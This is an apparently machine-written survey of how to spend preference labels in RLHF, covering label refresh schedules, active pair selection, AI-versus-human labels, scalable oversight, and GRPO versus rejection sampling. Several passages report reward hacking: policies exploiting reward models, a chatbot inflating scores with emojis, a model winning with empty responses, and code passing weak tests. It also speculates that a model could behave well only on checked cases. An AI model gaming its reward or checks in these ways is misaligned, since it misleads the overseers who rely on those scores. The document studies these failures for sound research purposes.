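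Another experiment supports labelling current outputs. The researchers took the fine-tuned story graders from three successive rounds and used each to train a new policy from the starting model. All three graders agreed with the expert about equally well on the starting model's stories, so a test on those stories would not have distinguished them. After several hundred training steps, however, the later graders agreed with the expert better. The graders from the second and third rounds recovered the whole gap, but the first, which had seen only the starting model's stories, did not.

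Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, on two tasks. Their expert was a language model that both trained the grader and judged the results, so human experts might give less consistent feedback and lead to smaller gains.

### How often to refresh the labels

Gao and colleagues used their formula for reinforcement learning to estimate the value of extra rounds. Suppose the policy moves a total distance d, measured as the square root of the KL divergence, in k equal rounds with a new reward model for each. One round gives a gold reward of (d/k) × (a − b log(d/k)), so k rounds give

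d × (a − b log d + b log k).

Using k rounds instead of one adds b × d × log k to the gold reward. With the earlier illustrative values of a = 0.6, b = 0.2 and d = 7.4, one round gives a gold reward of 1.48. Two rounds add 1.03 to that, four add 2.05 and eight add 3.08. Each doubling adds the same amount, so each additional round adds less than the one before.

If every round has a fixed cost c, expressed in units of gold reward, the net benefit is greatest when

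k = b × d / c.

With the same values and c = 0.3, this gives about five rounds. Halving the fixed cost doubles the best number of rounds. A worse reward model, with a larger b, also raises the best number.

The estimate assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. It will be too optimistic if the team splits a fixed number of labels between the rounds, because the early reward models then learn from less data. It also describes a policy that keeps training from where it stopped, which worked badly for Wolf and colleagues. The formula breaks down for very short rounds. Gao and colleagues note that new labels don't reduce the loss from random error, which is part of a. Even so, the slowing gains are consistent with the plateau that Wolf's group found after three rounds.

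Delay is often the largest part of the fixed overhead for each batch of labels. The first 20,000 labels in the DeepMind experiment took 313 batches, but they came from a simulator that answered immediately. If human labellers took a week to return each batch, collecting those labels would take six years. The periodic method needs only eight batches for all 200,000 prompts, which would take two months at the same pace. Very frequent updates therefore suit an AI judge or labellers who answer while training runs. With a contractor who delivers weekly, a few large rounds are more realistic.

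A team can also decide when to buy labels based on the policy's behaviour. One way is Ye and Benton's check on 100 responses, which works with any source of labels. Anthropic's 2022 project used a method that needs no new labels. The researchers split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimised the policy against one of them. The two models' scores agreed at first, but later the unused model gave lower scores. This divergence is a sign that the policy has begun to exploit the model it is optimised against, though the method would miss errors that both models share.

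Nie and colleagues adopted a simpler rule after a failed release. Their reward model for user conversations scored the twelfth version of the chatbot higher than the previous one 70.7% of the time, when 50% to 65% was normal. A second reward model, trained on conversations with internal testers, scored the new version higher only 43.7% of the time. In a week-long test with real users, a measure of how much people used the chatbot fell by 2.9%. The new version also used far more emojis. The team now aims for a win rate of about 60% per update and treats anything above 65% as a warning. They followed this rule for the three later versions and engagement rose again, but the threshold comes from a few releases of one product.

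The prompts also need refreshing, because in a chat they include the model's own earlier replies. Nie and colleagues trained two policies from the same checkpoint, one on recent conversations with the latest model and the other on conversations with older versions. Their measure of chatbot use was 10.6% higher for the policy trained on recent conversations.

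## Spending a small label budget

When labels are scarce, a team has to decide which responses to have judged and how carefully to have each one judged. Both choices matter less when labels are plentiful, because a large random sample covers most of what the labellers could teach. In the DeepMind experiment, the exploration method did better than a similar one that picked pairs at random. This suggests that choosing responses carefully can help, although other experiments have found no benefit.

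### Labelling what the model is unsure about

The simplest selection rule is uncertainty sampling, which sends labellers the examples that the current model finds hardest to predict. If the model expects response a to beat response b with probability p, its uncertainty is the entropy

−p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

The entropy of the model's prediction is 0.69 nats when it gives one response a probability of p = 0.5 of being preferred, and 0.20 at p = 0.95, so choosing pairs by entropy mostly gives labellers pairs that the model considers close. But people themselves may disagree about some of these pairs, and then another label helps little. The DeepMind method avoids such pairs by choosing ones on which its small networks disagree.

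Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ActiveDPO*, use the policy's own gradients instead. For each pair, the program computes a list of numbers, g, which shows how much a small change in each parameter would change the reward gap that the policy implies. It also keeps a matrix V, the sum of g gᵀ over all the pairs chosen so far. It then picks the pair with the highest value of

√(gᵀ V⁻¹ g).

Suppose a model has two parameters and V starts at 1 for each. After nine labelled pairs with g = (1, 0), V is 10 for the first parameter and still 1 for the second. Another pair with g = (1, 0) scores √(1/10), or 0.32, while a pair with g = (0, 1) scores 1. The rule therefore gives higher scores to pairs unlike those people have already judged. For a real model, the program computes gradients for a small set of added parameters and compresses them to 8,192 numbers.

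Lin and colleagues tested ActiveDPO with three models of 2 to 7 billion parameters, on TL;DR summaries and long answers to questions. In each round, the model being trained wrote three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave 3,000 pairs. An existing reward model labelled 50 of these pairs and also judged the results. ActiveDPO reached higher average rewards than random selection and two earlier selection methods. The researchers report that the methods tend to perform more alike with larger models and very noisy datasets.

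ActiveDPO looks for parameters that earlier labels have left uncertain, but some parameters hardly affect what the policy writes. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* takes this into account. It proves that, with n labels and enough data, the shortfall of a DPO policy from the best one is at most proportional to

trace(I × Σ⁻¹) / n.

Here Σ is the average of g gᵀ over the chosen pairs, and I measures how strongly each parameter affects the policy's output. A matching lower bound shows that no other way of using the same labels could do better by more than a constant factor.

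In a simple case, each label gives information about only one of two parameters, which have importance 4 and 1. If a share w of the labels goes to the first parameter, the trace is 4/w + 1/(1 − w). An equal split gives 10, and the best split, w = 2/3, gives 9, so careful selection saves 10% of the labels. With importance 100 and 1, the best split saves 40%. Selection is therefore most valuable when a few parameters matter much more than the rest and random pairs rarely give information about them.

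The method chooses all its pairs before any labels arrive. On a synthetic task that fitted the theory exactly, its shortfall was 58% to 61% smaller than ActiveDPO's. But the researchers also ran ActiveDPO in a single batch, so it could not use the labels from one round to choose pairs for the next.

They also compared the method with an arbitrary choice of pairs on real language models. With GPT-2-large and film reviews, 175 comparisons selected from 1,000 gave a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model, they selected half of the 160,800 pairs in Anthropic's dialogue data, and GPT-4.1 preferred the resulting policy's answers more often.

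### Exploring on purpose

A selection rule can only choose among responses that the policy has written. If the best kind of response is very rare, the candidates may never include it. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, prove that ordinary online DPO can then fail for a long time, even with true labels for every new pair. They construct a case with only two possible responses in which there is a fixed chance that the policy stays well below the best one for

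½ × exp(1/(8β))

rounds. With β = 0.01, close to the value that InstructGPT used, that is about 134,000 rounds.

Their method, XPO, adds one term to the loss:

DPO loss + α × Σ log π(reference response).

The sum is over responses sampled from the reference policy. Lowering this term makes those responses less likely and moves probability to responses the reference policy rarely produces, while the DPO loss keeps the policy consistent with the labels. In each round, labellers compare one response from the current policy with one from the reference policy.

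Reinforcement learning researchers call this approach optimism in the face of uncertainty. The policy acts as if untested responses were as good as the data allow. It earns a high reward if they are that good, and otherwise the next labels correct the overestimate.

For XPO, the number of labels needed to come within ε of the best policy grows in proportion to C/ε². C is small when some fixed mix of responses covers all the policies under consideration well, even if the reference policy covers them poorly. The proof assumes that the model can represent the best policy and that training exactly minimizes the loss, which is hard to guarantee for a neural network. In a preliminary experiment, XPO matched the performance of methods without its exploration bonus while using significantly fewer labels.

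The full bound also contains a factor that grows at least as fast as exp(4R), where R is the range of the rewards. For R = 3, that factor is about 163,000. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, trace it to comparisons with weak opponents. Suppose two responses have rewards 5 and 6, and labellers compare each with a response whose reward is 0. The two responses win 99.3% and 99.8% of the time, so telling them apart with reasonable confidence takes about 2,000 comparisons of each, but only about 15 if labellers compare them directly.

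The remedy is to periodically replace the policy that writes the second response, so that this opponent improves too. The bonus also changes, from the reward itself to the probability of beating that opponent. With these changes, the number of labels required by the guarantee grows only as a power of R.

*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) shows that optimistic methods can also collect uninformative comparisons. In one example, response A is the best of three, and the bonus depends on how uncertain the rewards of B and C are relative to A. The method keeps sampling B and C because they might be much better than A. But it draws both responses from the current policy, so labellers compare B with C, which doesn't show how either compares with A. With probability at least 16%, this lasts for ½ × exp(R/β) rounds, or about 11,000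 when R/β = 10. A second example shows that drawing one response from a fixed reference policy, as XPO does, can fail because of the weak-opponent problem.

Li and Yan instead compare a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy, and measure uncertainty relative to the current policy. Over T rounds, the total shortfall grows like T^((β+1)/(β+2)), with no exponential factors. For small β, halving the average shortfall takes about four times as many rounds. The proof covers only a single prompt, and the bound grows with the number of possible responses, so the bound is too large to be useful for text.

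A third criticism concerns the bonus itself, which in several methods is the highest value of the standard objective that any policy can reach under the reward model. Adding 10 to every reward raises this value by 10 but changes neither the predicted labels nor the best policy. Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, prove that with a KL penalty such a bonus leads to the same policies as no bonus. XPO's extra term doesn't have this problem, because it depends directly on the policy's probabilities.

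They propose bonuses that more strongly favour responses the reference policy rarely produces. In their experiments, these bonuses generally improved on training without one, and the best version beat XPO. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a growing group of methods that add a bonus to DPO.

### When random choice does as well

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared random pairs with an active selection rule in online DPO. The rule picked the prompts on which the policy's responses were most uncertain, then the pairs with the largest gap in implied reward. A reward model or a GPT-5 model supplied the labels and judged the trained policy against the starting one. The researchers also measured the change in average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks to detect damage to other abilities. The table shows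 averages over three runs of harmlessness training. DeBERTa is a small, weak reward model.

| Labels from | Policy | Win rate, random | Win rate, selected | Benchmark change, random | Benchmark change, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | Llama-3.2-3B | 73.7% | 96.5% | −11.5 | −0.9 |
| DeBERTa | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9% | 96.7% | −5.3 | −2.1 |
| DeBERTa | Gemma-2B | 78.9% | 97.4% | −12.4 | −0.4 |
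| GPT-5-mini | Llama-3.2-3B | 85.5% | 78.5% | +0.1 | +1.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | Gemma-2B | 68.5% | 65.1% | +0.3 | +0.8 |

With GPT-5-mini, random pairs gave a higher win rate than selected pairs for all three policies. With DeBERTa, some random runs collapsed but no selected runs did, which explains the large differences in the averages. A high win rate from a weak judge is also poor evidence of quality. In one run with another reward model, Gemma-2B ended up returning only empty responses, while its win rate according to that reward model rose above 70%. Changing the labeller affected benchmark scores more than changing the selection rule.

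Selection also took 181 seconds per cycle of labelling and training, compared with 9 for random choice. Oh and colleagues consider the extra time hard to justify, which is true when an AI judge supplies the labels but less so when humans do. At an assumed $4 an hour for the processor, the extra time costs 19 cents per cycle, less than a single human comparison at $1.

Ye and Benton also found no benefit from selection when they updated their weak grader's instructions. From a pool of about 100 responses, they chose which critiques to use at random, by how much the grader's repeated scores varied, or by how far its scores differed from the expert's. None of the rules made the grader agree better with the expert. The third rule should have had a large advantage, because it used expert scores for the whole pool. But each set of instructions could incorporate only about five to ten critiques,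 and two sets written from the same critiques differed more than the selection rules did. The main limit was probably how well critiques could be turned into instructions.

Oh and colleagues attribute their result to the strength of modern pretrained models, whose responses are varied and informative enough without selection. The convergence Lin's group saw in larger models supports this. But DeepMind's exploration method worked with a 9-billion-parameter policy, larger than any Oh's group tested, so model strength can't be the whole explanation.

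The quality of the uncertainty estimate is a better explanation. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the information a label gives about a reward gap is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that one response is preferred to the other. This product is 0.25 when the two rewards are equal and 0.045 when they differ by 3. Once the policy's implied rewards are fairly accurate, a rule that selects pairs with large gaps therefore favours labels that provide little information. Lin and colleagues had already tested nearly the same rule on Llama-2 and found it worse than random selection. They suggest that it helps early on, when many of the large estimated gaps are wrong. Oh's experiment is therefore strong evidence against this rule but weaker evidence against selection in general.

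The number of candidates matters too, though probably less than how well the selection rule estimates a label's usefulness. Suppose usefulness follows a normal distribution. A perfect rule that keeps the top tenth of candidates gets labels 1.8 standard deviations more useful than average, and one that keeps the top sixtieth, as in ActiveDPO, gets labels 2.5 standard deviations more useful. If the rule's scores correlate at only 0.2 with true usefulness, the gains shrink to 0.35 and 0.5. Before relying on a rule, a team could use labels it already has to check whether the model tends to get high-scoring pairs wrong.

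### Many cheap labels or a few good ones

Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied how to divide a budget between good labels and cheaper, weak ones. Their tasks were yes-or-no versions of standard language tests, such as science questions and commonsense reasoning. A good label was the correct answer and cost a notional $1, while a weak label came from a model with 0.5 billion parameters and cost 10 cents. They trained Llama-3 8B first on the weak labels and then on the good ones, and tried different mixtures for each budget. The table shows the best result, averaged over three tasks. The last column is calculated from the mixture and the prices.

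| Budget | Accuracy | Weak labels, share of all labels | Weak labels, share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% | about 50% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% | about 4% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% | 0% |

Mallen and Belrose distinguish three budget ranges. With a very small budget, a team can't afford enough weak or good labels, and ten weak labels improve the model more than one good one. With a medium budget, it can buy weak labels until more of them stop helping, then spend the rest on good ones. With a large budget, good labels alone are enough to train the model fully. The boundaries depend on the task, but on average over five tasks, buying only good labels was already best at $1,024.

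Using uncertainty sampling to choose which examples got good labels after the weak stage raised accuracy from 77% to 79% with a $257 budget, which is within the margin of error, and made no difference at the other budgets. Putting two labelled examples in the prompt helped more, raising accuracy from 70% to 75% with a $65 budget. It hardly mattered whether those examples had good or weak labels.

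Larger models needed fewer good labels. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, 1,024 good labels did not reliably bring out the knowledge stored in Llama-3 8B, but 256 brought out most of the knowledge in Llama-3 70B. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% with about ten, although its earlier training may have prepared it for such questions. If the pattern holds, the best use of a given budget shifts from more labels towards better ones as models get stronger.

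The weak labels cost more than their stated prices, because the small model was first trained on 8,000 correct answers that the budgets leave out. The experiment also used classification tasks, where the larger model mostly knew the answers and had to learn what the task was. A policy that has to write in a new way may need more labels of both kinds.

### Combining AI and human labels

Most teams get their cheap labels from an AI judge and their good ones from people. The price gap can be much wider than Mallen and Belrose assumed, but collecting more labels from an AI judge doesn't remove its bias.

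Suppose a team wants to know how often users would prefer one model's answers to another's, and the true figure is near 50%. With 100 human labels, the standard error is 5 percentage points. An AI judge with a bias of 5 points stays about that far off however many pairs it labels. The team can do better by having the AI judge 10,000 pairs and people judge 400 of them, then adding the average difference on those 400 (human label minus AI label) to the AI's overall average. If the AI and the people agree on 90% of pairs, the standard error is about 1.6 points. Matching that with human labels alone would take nearly 1,000 of them.

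Dong and colleagues extend this idea to their setting of AI guesses, human choices and true answers. Their method uses a small set of true answers to estimate where further information would help most. It then sets each item's probability of getting a true answer, a human choice or neither, to make the final estimate as precise as the budget allows. They prove that this estimate is at least as precise as that of a natural baseline, even if the initial estimates are poor.

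The method beat simpler ways of dividing the budget in a test on the politeness of online requests, with guesses from GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1. However, the researchers calculated the choices from human politeness scores, so the chosen guess was always the one closer to the truth. People comparing two guesses quickly would sometimes choose the wrong one.

There is less evidence on mixing AI and human labels when training a policy. *AlpacaFarm* found differences between simulated and human feedback, which suggest that a mixture tuned on AI labels may not be the best one for people.

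### How much care each judgement can get

The trade-off between quantity and quality also affects how well people can supervise more capable AI systems, a problem researchers call scalable oversight. In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, Shlegeris (2024) considers an AI whose actions people could judge individually if they had long enough, but which takes far too many actions for that. Shlegeris argues that this case is more central than the one researchers often picture, in which no human could understand the AI's actions. The purpose of oversight techniques is then to get better judgements for a given amount of human time.

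For example, a reviewer of AI-written software may be able to find a hidden security flaw in a change by studying the surrounding program and the AI's tests, but can't do this for every change. A project with $1 million to spend on experts who earn $100 an hour can pay for 36 seconds per judgement if it needs a million judgements, or an hour per judgement if it needs only 10,000. Shlegeris therefore considers it very important to know how many labels powerful models will need. If they learn from fewer examples, the best strategy may be to buy far fewer labels than developers do today and spend much more on each. Mallen and Belrose's results for larger models weakly support this.

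He also distinguishes throughput, the number of judgements a team can collect, from latency, how long each one takes to arrive. More reviewers can raise throughput without making any single review faster. Slow judgements leave agents waiting for approval and make online training less effective.

One reader objected that an action may make no sense on its own. In a maze, nobody can judge a left turn without knowing the whole route. Shlegeris replied that the overseer needs to know only how good the AI's answer is, not what the best answer would be. Another reader agreed with the quantitative view but said it leaves out debates between AIs in which one side makes an argument whose flaw is very hard for anyone to find, so more time may not settle the debate. Shlegeris accepts that some actions are so subtle that judging one would cost more than the whole project.

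Nobody knows how many labels it will take to make future models behave as people intend. Larger pretrained models learn from fewer examples, and perhaps only the last rounds of training need very careful labels. A capable model might learn from unlabelled text how people evaluate its behaviour, and then need only a few labels to make meeting those standards its goal. But a reward carries little information, and reinforcement learning from scratch can take tens of millions of attempts to master a simple video game. Harder and more specialised tasks may need more guidance, and a model that has learned exactly how people evaluate it could exploit that.

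The number of labels needed affects how a developer should organise the work. Millions of labels would require many workers, training materials, quality control and protection against people who enter false labels on purpose. If a few thousand were enough, experts could examine each one, and the developer could consult the public about them. Some researchers hope that a few hundred hours of human feedback will be enough. Others reply that early projects already used thousands of hours, and that 1% of a large training budget could pay for more than a hundred times as much.

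A more basic objection is that even with perfect labels, a model could behave well on the examples people check and differently on others, as the example of policies P and Q showed. A small set of careful labels would be less likely than a larger set to include a case that reveals this.

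## Rejection sampling and reinforcement learning when checking is cheap

When a program can check every response, as in mathematics with known answers, a team no longer has to choose which responses to check, but it still has to decide how to train on the results. It can train the model to imitate its own correct responses, or run reinforcement learning on both the correct and incorrect ones.

### Two ways to use a verdict

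Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is the simpler method:

1. The model writes several responses to each problem.
2. The checker marks them, and the program throws away the wrong ones.
3. The program fine-tunes the model on the rest, with the same loss as ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

In the iterated form, the fine-tuned model writes the responses for the next round.

GRPO uses the wrong responses too:

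1. The current policy writes a group of responses to each problem, often eight or sixteen.
2. The checker gives each response a score of 1 or 0.
3. The program subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives the response's advantage.
4. The program changes the parameters to make each response more or less probable, in proportion to its advantage.
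5. It discards the responses and starts again with the updated policy.

If the program takes several training steps on the same responses, it also computes the ratio of each token's current probability to its probability when the policy generated it. Once that ratio leaves a set range, such as 0.8 to 1.2, a rule called clipping stops the program from rewarding further movement in that direction.

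Suppose the model writes eight responses to a problem and two are correct. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning trains on those two and ignores the other six. In GRPO the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct response has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433, or −0.58. The table shows the weight each response receives. It includes Reinforce, an older policy-gradient method, with a reward of 1 for a correct response and −1 for a wrong one.

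| Method | Two of eight correct | All eight correct | All eight wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | +1 for correct, 0 for wrong | +1 each | 0 each |
| Reinforce | +1 for correct, −1 for wrong | +1 each | −1 each |
| GRPO | +1.73 for correct, −0.58 for wrong | 0 each | 0 each |

When all eight responses in a group get the same score, every score equals the average, so every advantage is zero and GRPO learns nothing from the group. If the model solves a problem half the time, 99% of groups of eight contain both right and wrong responses. That share falls to 34% at a success rate of 5% and to 8% at 1%.

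The methods are more alike than the table suggests. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) points out that rejection-sampling fine-tuning is itself a kind of policy-gradient method, with a reward of 1 or 0. All such methods rely on the identity

gradient of the success rate = average of (reward × gradient of log π(response)),

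where the average runs over responses from the current policy π. With a reward of 0, the wrong responses drop out and only the imitation of correct ones remains. Subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change the average, because probabilities always add up to one and the average gradient of log π is therefore zero. So for a single step on fresh responses, all three methods push the success rate on a given problem in the same direction on average. They differ in how noisy that push is and in how much weight each problem gets. GRPO favours rare successes. A single correct response out of eight has an advantage of 2.65, while each correct response in a group with seven correct has only 0.38.

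The identity no longer holds when the responses come from an older version of the model, so the choice between the methods should matter more in that case.

### When the responses are stale

In *Is It RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) compared the methods on the same problems with the same checker. Each problem gives a range of whole numbers, a few steps for filtering or changing them, and a final operation such as a sum or a median. The answer is one integer. The model was Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with 4 billion parameters. The three training sets were 100 easy problems, 100 problems of mixed difficulty, and a curated set of the 73 mixed-difficulty problems that the starting model had solved between one and seven times in eight attempts.

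For rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the starting model wrote 192 responses to each problem before training began. GRPO took 300 steps, with eight responses to each of eight problems per step, for a total of 19,200 responses on each set. Fine-tuning used the same number on the easy and mixed sets but 14,016 on the curated set. Chaudhry tried nine settings for each fine-tuning run but ran GRPO with one published recipe, so poor tuning of fine-tuning can't explain a GRPO advantage. The table shows accuracy on 300 new problems, averaged over three runs. The starting model scored 67.3%.

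| Training | Easy problems | Mixed problems | Curated problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | 65.9% | 69.6% | 66.9% |
| Iterated rejection-sampling fine-tuning | – | – | 70.1% |
| GRPO | 74.3% | 78.8% | 77.8% |

GRPO scored 8 to 11 points higher than fine-tuning on every set, and one round of fine-tuning hardly improved on the starting model. GRPO's responses were longer and were cut off at the length limit more often, and cut-off responses counted as wrong. Even when Chaudhry treated every cut-off response from fine-tuning as right and every one from GRPO as wrong, GRPO stayed at least 6 points ahead.

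Most of GRPO's gain on the mixed and curated sets came from hard problems, perhaps partly because rejection sampling collects few examples of them. In the mixed set, 34 of the 100 problems were hard, but they supplied only 595 of the 7,961 correct responses, or 7%. Chaudhry suggests that limiting the number of examples per problem might narrow the gap. Removing the problems that the model always or never solved did not help.

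In the iterated version, the model wrote 64 responses per problem in each of three rounds. This closed 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap on the curated set, or about 30%. That estimate is rough, since evaluating the same model on a different machine could change its accuracy by up to 2.3 points. The other 70% comes from everything else GRPO does differently. It learns from wrong responses and refreshes its samples 300 times rather than three, and in this experiment it also had a higher learning rate and more responses. Chaudhry did not separate these effects.

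### When the responses are fresh

Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, found almost no gap between rejection sampling and reinforcement learning. In each round of their rejection sampling method, RAFT, a model wrote four responses to each of 1,024 problems from a collection of about 860,000, and was then trained on the correct ones. RAFT++ adds the clipping and the correction for changed probabilities that GRPO uses. The table shows average accuracy on three mathematics tests.

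| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| Reinforce | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| Reinforce, uniform groups removed | 56.4% | 28.5% |
| PPO | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |

RAFT++ never trains on a wrong response, yet it came within a point of GRPO on both models. It improved faster than GRPO for about the first 100 rounds. Word choices under RAFT++ then became much less varied, and its progress slowed while GRPO kept improving. If a problem has many good solutions and the model trains on only the two it wrote, it becomes less likely to write the others. Xiong and colleagues conclude that wrong responses are useful mainly because they keep the policy exploring. Loosening the upper clipping limit kept the responses more varied and improved RAFT++ late in training.

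Removing problems on which every response was wrong improved Reinforce more than any other single change. On such a problem, Reinforce makes all four responses less likely without any indication of what would be better. The effect cancels out over many draws but adds noise to each batch. GRPO ignores these problems automatically, and Xiong and colleagues consider this its main advantage over Reinforce. But when they changed Reinforce only by subtracting each group's average reward, its reward did not improve. This is hard to reconcile with their view, because the subtraction also cancels the effect of groups in which every response gets the same reward.

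The two studies differ in several ways, but the age of the responses is probably the most important. Chaudhry's fine-tuning runs passed several times over the starting model's responses to at most 100 problems, whereas RAFT drew new responses every round from a huge supply of problems. According to the identity, imitating correct responses and running GRPO should be most alike when the responses are new. The similar results of semi-online DPO and GRPO in the experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues also support this explanation. Chaudhry agrees that the two studies' results don't contradict each other, but did not test fine-tuning with new responses at every step, so the explanation is likely but unconfirmed.

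Results from the Qwen2.5-Math family also need some caution. In *Prompt Replay*, Baroian and Berger (2026) warn that these models gain accuracy easily, even from rewards that have little to do with correctness, and that findings on them often don't carry over to other models. This is less of a worry here because the pattern on Llama is similar.

### Reliability or new abilities

Chaudhry also gave each model 64 attempts at each of 100 test problems. The starting model solved 98% of them at least once, and the GRPO models solved about 96%, a difference within the margin of error. But the success rate of a single random attempt rose from 42.5% to between 70% and 77%. GRPO had made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes.

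Part of that rise came from learning to present answers properly. When Chaudhry rewarded any complete response that stated a final answer, right or wrong, single-attempt success rose from 42.5% to 60.3%. No fine-tuning run achieved as much, so the gains from fine-tuning on this measure may come entirely from better formatting.

A test can't show much growth in what a model can solve if the starting model already solves 98% of the problems. On harder competition problems, *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (Ritter, Oertell and colleagues, 2026) found that reinforcement learning raised the share solved within k attempts for every k from 1 to 256. Reinforcement learning can therefore do more than make existing successes more frequent, at least within a few hundred attempts, but it still needs some success to start from.

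### Generation becomes the scarce resource

Baroian and Berger report that generating responses takes most of the computing power in GRPO training, and much of it goes to groups the model learns nothing from because every response gets the same score. In Chaudhry's runs on mixed problems, 26% to 29% of groups were like this in the first 25 steps. In the last 25 steps, 61% to 70% were, because the model had learned to solve many of the problems every time.

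One fix is to keep sampling until each batch contains enough mixed groups. DAPO, a well-known variant of GRPO, does this, but *Buffer Matters* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that it needs about four times as many responses as GRPO. Knowing in advance which problems will produce mixed groups would reduce the number of responses needed.

Baroian and Berger use the model's own recent results to choose training problems. Without the division by the standard deviation, the strength of the training signal from a problem with success rate p is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.05 at p = 0.05. They store problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time and rank them by how close the rate was to 50%. After a wait of ten steps, each problem can return to training up to 15 times, and returning problems fill up to three quarters of a batch. The model always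 writes new responses to them. Across two model families, this reduced the number of wasted groups and made accuracy rise faster at first, but ordinary training eventually caught up, which Baroian and Berger attribute to reusing the same problems too aggressively.

A team can save more by training on old responses as well. Ritter and colleagues designed a method for this called OAPL. Let μ be an older copy of the policy that writes the responses. OAPL uses the standard objective with μ as the reference policy. As in the derivation of DPO, rearranging the solution gives

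β log(π(response)/μ(response)) = reward − V,

where V = β log(average of exp(reward/β)), and the average runs over responses from μ. V is the β log Z term that cancels in DPO. Here the group provides an estimate of it. The program trains the policy by reducing the squared difference between the two sides of the equation.

In the example with two correct responses out of eight and β = 1, V is log((2e + 6)/8), or 0.36. The target for a correct response is 0.64, so the policy should make it exp(0.64) = 1.9 times as likely as μ does. The target for a wrong response is −0.36, so the policy should make it 0.7 times as likely. Meeting both targets raises the success rate from 25% to 48%. The targets stay fixed while the policy trains, so the program can take many steps towards them without generating new responses. In practice, the researchers used one value of β to estimate V and another in the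 loss.

On competition mathematics, OAPL refreshed the copy of the model that generates responses only every 50 steps and still outperformed GRPO, whose responses were at most one step old. OAPL also remained stable when refreshing every 100 steps. GRPO's responses became much less varied during training, while OAPL's did not.

For programming, the researchers compared OAPL with DeepCoder, a public model that other developers had trained with a variant of GRPO. Starting from the same 14-billion-parameter model, they generated eight responses to every problem in DeepCoder's training set and trained for about 400 steps without refreshing the copy. They then generated responses to 4,000 of the problems and trained on those for four passes. The resulting model matched or slightly beat DeepCoder using about 200,000 responses, while DeepCoder had used about 650,000. DeepCoder's total falls to 580,000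 if responses generated under a lower length limit each count as half. The comparison somewhat favours OAPL, because the researchers reported the best of four saved versions and DeepCoder's developers may not have tried to limit the number of responses.

The total compute a team saves depends on the share it uses for generation. If generation takes 80%, cutting the number of responses to a third lowers the total by about 53%, provided training uses as much compute as before. If generation takes half, the same cut lowers the total by 33%.

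BAPO, a method from Wan and colleagues, keeps GRPO-style training but chooses more carefully what goes into each batch. It starts with fresh problems that have mixed results. It then retests problems that the model used to fail and adds those it can now solve. If there is still room, it reuses good groups of responses from the last three steps, since older ones could make training unstable. On mathematics, planning and geometry tasks, BAPO improved on GRPO by 12.5% on average. It also solved 40.7% of the problems that the starting models had consistently failed. The starting models could probably already solve some of these occasionally, because a model with a 5% success rate on a problem fails eight times in a row 66% of the time.

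Robotics researchers have long faced the same choice. In his lecture notes *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, Lee (2026) recommends PPO when new trials are quick to collect, as when a computer simulates many robots in parallel. When trials require a real robot, he suggests methods that repeatedly train on stored experience, such as TD3 and SAC. Old data can introduce errors, so neither approach is always better. A short mathematics answer is like a simulated trial, while a long response or an agent's hour of work on a website is closer to a trial with a real robot. *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies the stored-experience approach to such agents. It trains a model on past interactions to predict in words what an action will lead to, then uses the model's critiques to improve the policy.

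### Checkers that accept wrong answers

Everything so far assumes the checker is right. A proof checker accepts only valid proofs, but a test suite can miss mistakes. He, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *HARDTESTGEN*, give the example of a program that adds up the distances from every point in a tree-shaped network to its root. A naive program follows each path to the root separately. In a random tree the paths are short, so the program finishes quickly and passes. If the network is one long chain of 100,000 points, it needs about 5 billion steps and runs out of time. Random tests would almost never include such a chain.

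More sampling can't correct wrong answers that pass the tests. Suppose each attempt at a problem has a 20% chance of being correct and a 5% chance of being wrong but passing the tests. If a program samples until something passes, the accepted answer has a 20/(20 + 5), or 80%, chance of being correct, however many attempts the program makes. A model that gets 85% right on the first attempt will therefore always be more accurate.

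Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern on two sets of short programming tasks. They used the original tests to check each program and a much larger set of hidden tests to determine whether it was correct. Weaker models produced more programs that passed the original tests but failed the hidden ones. Several of these models would not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, even with unlimited attempts.

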